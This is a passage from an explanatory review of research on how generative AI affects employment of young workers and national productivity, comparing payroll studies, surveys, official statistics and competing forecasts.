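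The evidence of a decline within firms is still fairly good, but the most exposed group no longer shows the largest decline, which it should if exposure were the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the plain comparison because it requires no modeling choices. That comparison is easier to understand, but it doesn't control for shocks to particular firms or industries, so it is weaker evidence about AI.

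### Fewer new hires

The number of young workers in exposed occupations fell because employers hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022 in both the most and least exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. The group can shrink without layoffs because people leave it when they turn 26. A firm that stopped recruiting graduates would have nobody aged 22 to 25 after four years.

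A general slowdown in hiring, unrelated to AI, could also explain the gap. American firms have been hiring and firing less, which hurts people looking for their first job. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a slowdown could reduce the number of young workers more in those occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree, so the slowdown is unlikely to explain all of it.

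Base pay hardly changed. Starting pay for young new hires showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI, although the records exclude bonuses and company shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs. Pay within an occupation also can't show what happens to people who fail to get into it. If a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop, she earns less than she expected, but salaries in software don't change. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, follows graduates by college major instead. It reports that in the most exposed majors, graduates' initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their initial earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

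### Automation and experience

If AI caused the decline, the decline should be largest where people use AI to replace work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which separate automation, where the user hands over a task, from uses that complement the worker. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth. The figure was about 4% for workers aged 26 to 30 and smaller for older workers. Complementary use had no significant association with employment growth for young workers and a small positive one for workers over 40.

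The researchers consider this their most direct evidence about how AI could be affecting jobs. Higher interest rates, for example, would not obviously hurt employment more in occupations where people hand tasks to Claude than in those where they work through tasks with it. The result for automation also held with newer data on Claude use. However, the data cover only one company's product, and occupations where people automate tasks may differ in other ways.

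Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. They had an AI model score 7,514 job titles on both. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this link was not significant after adjusting for education. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this link remained significant after the adjustment.

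Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, so employers still wanted experienced workers. Someone who expects AGI to take decades could see the contrast with young workers as a sign that AI cannot replace experience. But the records run only to June 2026, and they mostly reflect hiring decisions based on what employers knew about models from 2025 and earlier.

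### Education and trends before ChatGPT

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure. The researchers adjusted for three of them, comparing young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed of the five groups. These estimates use firms in the ADP records since January 2018:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
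| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3, so the data are consistent with no gap.

Adjusting for education is right if the pandemic disrupted schooling and left graduates less prepared for work, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without education as a range. Payroll data can't easily narrow that range, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few comparisons between similarly educated workers with very different exposure. Among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers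 have degrees, however, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which is evidence that education doesn't explain the whole gap.

Trends before ChatGPT are another problem. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose during the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. It then fell back to its earlier relative level by November 2022 and dropped about 17 points further by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline had only been the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped in late 2022.

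This is a good argument against the pandemic as the only cause, but the timing does little to show that AI was a cause. The relative decline was 13 points in the 2.4 years or so before ChatGPT, or more than 5 points a year, and 17 points in the 3.6 years after, or slightly less than 5 points a year. The decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived, so the case for AI depends on the decline continuing after its earlier cause should have faded. But few firms used the technology in 2023, so a sudden change would have been surprising.

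Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and say that they do not estimate a causal effect of AI.

### Interest rates and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to decline between those two events. Higher rates could have started the decline by making it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand.

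The table's adjustment for interest rates barely changes the gap, partly because many of the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, have low exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss software firms that had relied on low rates to grow. Two other findings are stronger evidence that interest rates don't explain the gap. It kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, and it was similar when the researchers left out technology firms or computer occupations.

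Interest rates may still explain the beginning of the decline. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls to an earlier version, the decline among young workers was not notable until 2024. By then AI was better and more firms used it, so SIEPR considers a direct effect more plausible from 2024 on than in 2022.

Remote work is harder to separate from AI because many jobs that people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI. New employees also learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which could make firms prefer people who already know the job. Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes a study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online professional profiles and job advertisements, in which junior workers' share of hiring fell in exposed jobs but remote work could explain the pattern. However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP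 records and included both factors, the link with AI exposure became stronger and the negative link with remote work disappeared.

The two teams also defined junior workers differently, one by the seniority of their role and the other by age. The two explanations overlap so much that differences in data can determine which one appears to matter. Jobs that people cannot do from home provide a cleaner test, and they include some highly exposed occupations, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Among these jobs too, young workers' employment grew more slowly where exposure was higher, so remote work is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

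### A smaller gap in national surveys

Compared with the American economy, the ADP sample has too many large firms and too many workers in exposed occupations, and it excludes firms that opened or closed during the period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample and 2.2 in the survey, where the confidence interval includes zero.

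Most of the disagreement between the ADP records and the survey comes from education, health care and public administration. Young workers in exposed occupations in these industries did slightly worse than others in the ADP records but 25 points better in the survey. These industries employ 24% of workers in the survey but only 16% in the ADP sample. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference, but even without weights the overall gap in the survey was only 4.7 points.

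The decline therefore seems real in white-collar businesses, but 19% is probably too high for the whole country. Some young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may have found similar work at hospitals, schools or new firms.

National unemployment figures also show little sign of an AI effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a monthly household survey to examine June to August 2026, when Fairlie and Wu expected any effect to be easiest to see. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they also counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the usual definition of unemployed. However, they found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

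These results are compatible with a decline in exposed jobs, since graduates who can't find those jobs may be working elsewhere, such as in shops. But they are evidence against the claim that AI has left large numbers of graduates without work. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, but the whole labor market had weakened. Across all ages, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the most exposed occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed. SIEPR cites a similar conclusion by Massenkoff and McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, and a finding by Crane and Soto at the Federal Reserve that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, but more slowly.

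### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks for disruption across the whole labor market. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in the affected occupations should shrink. According to the newsletter writer Friedman, the Lab measures this with an occupational dissimilarity index, which it calculates from the monthly household survey. The usual formula for such an index is:

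dissimilarity = ½ × the sum of |share of workers now − share at the start| over all occupations

Suppose that 50 of 100 workers are clerks, 30 are nurses and 20 are programmers. Later there are 45 clerks, 35 nurses and 20 programmers. The changes are 5, 5 and 0, and half their sum is 5, so the index is 5%. At least 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

The Lab's first report, in October 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) says the pattern looked similar to the early years of the personal computer in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, by the researchers themselves, adds that the mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in those periods, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs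 with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs was not rising.

The researchers compared their method to one that could detect a burning house but miss a small fire on the stove. The index could miss the ADP gap, since it would have risen by only about half a percentage point if young workers' jobs everywhere had changed as they did in the ADP sample. It would not rise at all if firms replaced young programmers with the same number of older ones, because it does not measure age.

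Computers and the internet eventually changed work a great deal, so the historical comparison shows that three years of small effects are normal even for an important technology, not that AI's effects will stay small. The researchers thought the pattern looked more like gradual change than the rapid takeoff that some forecasters expect. But those forecasts mostly concern what happens once AI can do far more than the chatbots of 2025, so a stable mix of occupations through 2025 is little evidence for or against them.

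The Lab has since updated the analysis regularly. In its October 14, 2026 update, it found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations still did not clearly follow the arrival of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that a 2026 follow-up, which adjusted for differences between exposed and less exposed occupations, also found no relationship between exposure and total employment.

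### Exposure and adoption give different answers

The American and Danish results seem to conflict, but the studies made different comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by their exposure to AI and found that young workers in the more exposed ones had fallen behind. Denmark had a similar decline in several exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it was about the same in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as in those that didn't.

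Both results can be correct. If every software firm halved its recruitment of graduates, whether or not it used AI, a comparison of programmers with nurses would show a large decline, while a comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't would show no difference. The Danish result is therefore good evidence against the simplest explanation, in which a firm adopts a chatbot and then needs fewer young people, but it can't rule out effects of AI that spread to firms not using it.

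Anything else that exposed occupations share, such as education or remote work, can distort comparisons by exposure. Exposure is also a poor guide to who uses AI. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, found that it accounts for only 14% of the variation in adoption between occupations. Their own index, which also considers workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI, accounts for almost 60%, although they inferred the costs partly from adoption itself, which improves the fit. The St. Louis Fed researchers found that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Misclassifying who uses AI would tend to hide a real effect, whereas the other characteristics that exposed occupations share could create a false one.

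Comparing adopters with non-adopters avoids some of these problems but has others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing Chandar and Klein Teeselink, list four:

- Firms choose whether to adopt. A fast-growing firm may buy AI because it can't hire quickly enough, which would make AI appear to create jobs.
- Adoption is hard to measure, partly because staff may use chatbots on their own accounts.
- Firms may cut hiring before they adopt AI, as Humlum and Vestergaard suggested Danish employers might have done.
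- Adoption affects other firms, such as rivals that lose clients.

The last problem can reverse the result. An agency might use AI to win clients from a rival and keep all 100 of its junior staff, while the rival goes from 100 junior staff to 90. Comparing the two firms would suggest that adopting AI helps young workers, although it eliminated ten of their jobs.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to account for the fact that firms choose whether to adopt AI by studying the foreign affiliates of companies that adopt it. A parent company's decision to adopt is less likely to depend on how many people its branch in another country needs. The study uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and identifies adopters by advertisements for work that involves generative AI. Junior workers' share of staff fell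 at adopters' affiliates relative to similar affiliates of other companies.

However, the share fell mainly because the affiliates employed more senior people. If an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors adds 10 seniors, its junior share falls from 40% to 36% without the loss of any junior jobs. A falling junior share, which Lambert and Schindler also measured, is therefore weak evidence that young people are losing work.

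Results vary widely in other comparisons of adopters with non-adopters. Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell sharply at American adopters while senior employment hardly changed. SIEPR cites a study of clients of the expense management company Ramp, in which employment at adopters grew by 10% over two years. Ramp's clients are disproportionately technology firms, and those that spent the most on AI may have been growing anyway.

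Even in Denmark, a comparison of adopters can find a decline. In the Danish central bank's study, Bonin and colleagues found that employment at early adopters fell 11% below its earlier trend, and that the number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below trend. They do not claim that AI caused the decline. Detecting it required monthly records. When they repeated the analysis with annual accounts, which most studies of adoption use, the uncertainty range was −8% to +5%, which includes both a serious loss of jobs and a healthy gain.

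ADP's records do not identify firms by name, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not directly compare firms that adopted AI with those that did not. They compared states instead. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use per worker, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states where many people use Claude probably also have more technology firms, which had other reasons to hire less after the pandemic.

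Better comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't may become harder to make. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues argue that the firms still not using it in 2025 are no longer a credible comparison group.

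## Surveys of workers and firms, and national productivity figures

Payroll records track jobs and pay but not output, so economists have estimated AI's effect on production by asking workers how much time it saves them, asking executives whether it has made their firms more productive, and looking for a change in official productivity figures. American workers report time savings that could have raised productivity by 1% to 2% since ChatGPT's release, while most executives report no effect. The national figures vary too much to show which group is closer to the truth.

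### Time saved by American workers

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track generative AI use with the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter. Participants join an online panel for a small payment, so they are not a random sample. The researchers weight the answers to match the government's main household survey. According to their St. Louis Fed paper on AI use, the results for hours worked, earnings and working from home are close to official figures. Their estimate of ChatGPT use is also close to one from a survey that recruited people from randomly chosen postal addresses.

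The table combines results from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026).

| | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

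To measure time saved, the researchers ask people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count everyone else as saving nothing. Assuming users work average hours, the typical saving per user in 2026 was about 5.5% of working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Danish users estimated about 3% in 2024. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar amounts. A quarter of recent users saved less than an hour, 31% saved one to two hours, and 15% saved three to four.

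The saving per user has hardly changed since November 2024, when it was 5.4%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). Almost all the growth in time saved therefore came from more people using AI, although the models improved greatly over those 18 months. People who started recently may use AI less than early users did, which would pull down the average. The survey also measures large savings poorly because its top answer is "more than 4" hours. A programmer who saves 20 hours a week with a coding agent gives the same answer as one who saves five.

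Bick and his coauthors used a standard model of production to convert time saved into productivity. In their first estimate, a saving of 1.4% of hours implied a productivity gain of 1.1%. In a later estimate, summarized in SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, a saving of 1.6% implied a gain of 1.3%. At the same ratio, the 2026 saving of 2.2% would imply a gain of about 1.7%.

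That is the total gain since generative AI arrived, not the gain per year. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share of hours saved rose by 0.36 percentage points, which would add about 0.3 points to annual productivity growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reached a similar figure by another route. The share of work hours spent using AI had risen from 4.1% to 5.7%, and reviews of workplace studies found gains of 15% to 30%:

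(5.7% − 4.1%) × 15% to 30% = about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points

Both calculations assume that workers use the saved time productively. Some probably take it as a break, especially if their employer doesn't know they use AI. Workers can also misjudge how much time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The estimate of 1.7% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for most jobs, though the cap on answers lowers it for heavy users.

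### How many use AI, and how much

In May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed. Gallup's surveys, reported by Tom's Hardware, put the share using any AI at work at 50% in the first quarter of 2026, but only 13% used it daily.

American use of AI at work is high by international standards. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 43% of American workers used AI in early 2026, while the share in six European countries ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The gap in hours was wider. Americans spent 5.2% of their work hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain and more than three times the share in Germany, France or Italy.

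Workers in the same job differ a lot in how much they use AI. Bick and colleagues showed almost 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. No task had an adoption rate above 70%. The kind of task explained only 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Also accounting for differences between individual workers raised this to 44%, but age, education, race and sex explained very little of the increase.

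The researchers think workers use AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it. Current users who were already using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than other current users, and the average worker had 4.7 tasks. That may be because early users are keener, but workers were also more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones people commonly use it for. If people carry what they learn from one task to the next, their use of AI will keep deepening even without better models.

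Estimates of AI adoption vary far more for firms than for workers. Allen's Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), gives estimates for firms of about 18% from Census Bureau data and 78% from a survey of executives.

The gap probably comes partly from counting workers instead of firms and partly from differences in the questions. The executives could choose from a list that included machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as text generation, and people who see a list remember uses they might otherwise forget. They may also know more about their firm than whoever fills in the Census form. The Census figure hides big differences between industries. About 60% of computing and web hosting firms used AI by spring 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

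### What executives report

The executive survey behind the 78% was part of a larger project. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys, and most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used some form of AI, and 41% used language models to generate text. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

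In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about 89% of respondents said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment. The researchers defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee. Respondents chose from five bands, and the researchers counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average gain was 0.29%.

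In November 2025, workers' reported time savings implied a productivity gain of about 1.6%, more than five times the average of 0.29% that American executives reported. Both answers can be honest, since saved time raises sales per employee only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. But an executive whose firm had become 1% more productive because of AI would have trouble noticing, and would probably choose "no impact". The executives' average is therefore likely to be too low, though the workers' figure is likely to be too high.

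Executives expect much more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Executives, United States | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Employees, United States | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Even so, 60% of firms expected no effect on productivity. The averages depend heavily on the 12% that expected a gain of more than 5%.

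Yotzov and colleagues note that these executives have a good record of forecasting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead. That is only mildly reassuring, since forecasting the effect of a new technology is very different from forecasting next year's sales. Executives have also been predicting gains from AI for some time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, describes an analysis of about 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. By the end of 2025, about 15% of the sentences on productivity mentioned AI. Around 95% of those sentences concerned future gains, a share that had held steady since 2023. That share should have fallen if firms had begun to see the gains they predicted in 2023.

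Economists have also pushed back their expectations for productivity gains. In June, Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reported a World Economic Forum survey in which economists thought most sectors were two years away from notable gains, longer than they had expected in January.

### Official productivity figures

The main labor productivity figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) covers nonfarm businesses, so it excludes government. The table shows the latest results from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the earlier annual estimate from *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*.

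| Period | Growth in labor productivity |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% annualized; 2.1% on the year |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised in December | 4.9% annualized; 2.4% on the year |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% a year |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% a year |

The 4.9% was the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but it is weak evidence about AI's effect. An annualized rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Productivity rose by about 1.2% in those three months, and the annualized rate in the previous quarter was 2.1%. Quarterly output fluctuates for reasons such as the timing of large orders, and annualizing makes these fluctuations about four times as large.

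The figures also change after publication. BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, mainly because new data showed faster growth in output. Mutikani (2026) reports that the government had raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. The BLS revision raised the level of productivity by 0.3%, as much as the total gain executives credited to AI over three years.

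Over the past year, productivity rose by 5.0% at nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing.

Averages over several years are more informative, but their interpretation depends on the baseline. Productivity growth since 2019 looks like a revival when compared with 2007 to 2019, because it has been 0.8 percentage points a year faster. But it has been only 0.1 points faster than the average since 1947, so it looks more like a return to normal after a weak decade. Almost three of the years since 2019 also came before ChatGPT was released.

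### The dispute over the pickup

Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the studies of customer support agents and young workers, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. New data had reduced the estimate of American job growth in 2025 by about 403,000, while output appeared to be growing quickly. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes him calling this combination "the hallmark of productivity growth". He calculated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade.

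Brynjolfsson connected this to the productivity J-curve, arguing that the economy was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase". But he said several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm the trend (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

Part of his evidence weakened within days. He had cited economic growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, a provisional figure based on incomplete data. The first official estimate was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, according to The Economist. The magazine put productivity growth for 2025 at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. The revision to jobs was also small, since 403,000 jobs are only about 0.25% of American payroll employment.

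Even 2.7% would not have shown that AI was responsible. The Economist calculates that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950. It also suggests other causes for 2025, including tighter immigration policy, which had removed many workers from farming and construction. Output per worker is relatively low in those industries, so losing workers there raises the average even if nobody becomes more productive.

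In a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo and colleagues conclude that the rise in productivity growth mostly predates current AI. ChatGPT can't have caused the part of the rise that came before its release. The timing is weaker evidence about recent years, because AI's effect could have grown as the earlier causes faded, leaving total growth the same. The staff finished most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter. They expect AI to have large effects on productivity eventually.

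Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, accepts the staff's conclusion and expects the gains to come. He thinks businesses will be eager to report them when they arrive.

Comparing industries might separate AI's effect from other causes, and some of these comparisons favor Brynjolfsson. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than the whole economy's. Across industries, *Mind the Gap* found that those where 10 percentage points more workers used AI had 2.9 points more productivity growth between late 2022 and late 2025, relative to their earlier trends. The researchers stress that this link may not be causal.

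It is in fact too strong to be entirely causal. About 43% of American workers used AI, so if the same relationship held for the economy as a whole, AI would have raised productivity by:

43 × 2.9 / 10 = 12.5%

Çakır Melek and Miller estimated growth of 2.5% a year, which comes to only about 7% over the period. Much of the link must therefore have another explanation. For example, industries that were already improving may have adopted AI more quickly.

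The Kansas City Fed article by Çakır Melek and Miller also shows that a few industries drove the pickup. Across industries that make up about 64% of the economy, gains and losses canceled out. The largest contributors were retail, information, professional services and real estate, which had also led before the pandemic. Manufacturing's contribution increased more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use AI less.

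### Building data centers and using AI

AI can raise output through investment or through efficiency, but only the efficiency gains are evidence about how useful AI is. When a company builds a data center, the construction work and American-made equipment count toward GDP immediately, even if nobody ever uses the building. When a law firm uses AI to review more leases in the same hours, output rises because people work more efficiently.

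Jason Furman, a Harvard economist cited by The Economist, estimated that data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Such estimates depend on how they treat imports, which GDP excludes. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million on foreign chips, the project adds only $40 million to GDP. Carollo and colleagues add that the building boom has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips enough to affect overall inflation.

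Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better guide to efficiency than labor productivity, which investment alone can raise. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) shows that labor productivity has grown solidly since 2022, but TFP only modestly. It uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data through 2025, the model gave a 57% probability of being in a high-growth period based on labor productivity, but only 21% based on TFP.

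The weak TFP figures are fairly good evidence that using AI had not yet raised efficiency by much. Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms buy AI through subscriptions and add little equipment, so gains from using it should appear mainly in TFP. However, TFP can understate progress during a building boom. A new data center and its machines count as capital before customers make full use of them, which temporarily makes the economy look less efficient.

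The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so researchers have to estimate its contribution indirectly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the agency that produces the accounts, finds signs that AI raises productivity. The result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

Some gains may not show up in the statistics. Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists who analyzed the earnings calls, suggests that AI lowers the value of whatever it makes abundant, such as marketing materials. A fall in price shouldn't by itself hide the gain, because statisticians adjust for prices. If an agency makes twice as many advertisements and sells each for half the price, its revenue stays the same, but statisticians should record twice the output. They would miss the gain only if they missed the fall in price, which is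 a real risk for products whose quality is hard to compare.

### How large an effect would stand out

Productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons, so a small AI effect could be real and still be impossible to see. A rough formula for the smallest effect that would stand out is:

extra growth per year = 2 × standard deviation of annual growth / √(number of years)

With a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which is roughly in line with American history, the thresholds are:

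| Years of data | Extra growth needed each year |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points |

These thresholds are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI and that one year's growth is unrelated to the next.

The workers' surveys imply an effect of about 0.3 points a year, which would take a century to stand out in the national figures. American executives expect AI to add 2.3% to productivity over three years, or almost 0.8 points a year. Even if they are right, detecting the effect with confidence from the national total alone would take about 15 years of data. The figures since 2022 are good evidence against an AI effect of 2 or 3 points a year so far, but they can't show whether the effect is a few tenths of a point or zero.

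Economists were slow to recognize the last boom for the same reason. Productivity surged in the second half of the 1990s as computers and the internet spread. The San Francisco Fed researchers ran their model using only data through 1997, and it showed a rising probability of a high-growth period, but no certainty. Labor productivity gave a stronger signal than TFP, as it does now. The researchers see this as a reason for cautious optimism. But if the model gives similar readings before a boom and during a temporary rise, it can't distinguish between them.

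If AI raised annual productivity growth by as much as 5 percentage points, a single year of data would probably be enough to show that something unusual was happening, although BLS would publish those data only after AI was already in wide use.

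## How large savings on tasks become small gains in output

Suppose AI makes an accountant 15% faster at tasks that fill 30% of her 40-hour week. Those tasks used to take 12 hours and now take 12 / 1.15, or about 10.4. She saves about 1.6 hours, or 4% of her week.

The average saving across her firm falls to 1.6% if only 40% of the staff use the tool, and to about 1.1% if each user also spends half an hour a week checking its work. Trials that time a whole job already include the checking, so anyone who starts from their results should not subtract it again.

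Wages are also only part of production costs. If they make up 57% of the firm's costs, a 1.1% saving in labor lowers total costs by 0.6%. So a tool that speeds up almost a third of the accountant's work by 15% makes the firm 0.6% more efficient.

### One formula, two forecasts

Economists apply the same arithmetic to whole countries. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, forecast that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.7% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used his formula and got 6.8%. In words, it is:

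TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI pays × average saving in labor cost × labor's share of costs

The formula relies on Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy, a small cost saving on a task raises TFP by roughly the size of the saving times the task's share of GDP. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both papers' inputs:

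| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | about 10 |

None of these differences is enormous, but the formula multiplies them together, so they produce a tenfold gap.

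The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu used ratings of which tasks language models could speed up. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that rates the abilities each job requires, which gives a much higher figure. That study did not measure shares of GDP, so they assumed the exposed share of GDP would be similar to its figure. Their exposure figure is probably their weakest input, because a job can require abilities that AI has and still include many tasks that AI can't do.

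Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. Their paper and Acemoglu's both start from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images), which found that using AI would be profitable in 23% of suitable tasks at then-current costs. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing would get 22% cheaper each year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would reach 80%. But neither paper had direct evidence for language models, which many firms can use through a subscription without building anything.

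The saving in labor cost is the input that comes from trials. Acemoglu averaged the 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% from an early version of the customer support study. Aghion and Bunel used about 25% for customer support because the gains grew after the first month. They added the 56% from the web server trial with programmers, which Acemoglu left out because the task was too narrow.

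So the trials account for little of the disagreement. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's 27%, they would still have forecast a gain of 4.6%. More precise trials would help to measure the saving per task, but not how many tasks AI can help with or where firms will find it worth using.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) shows how much depends on those other inputs. It treats about 42% of jobs as exposed, roughly twice Acemoglu's share of tasks. But it keeps his assumption that using AI is profitable in 23% of cases, and forecasts a gain of only 1.5% by 2035, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025).

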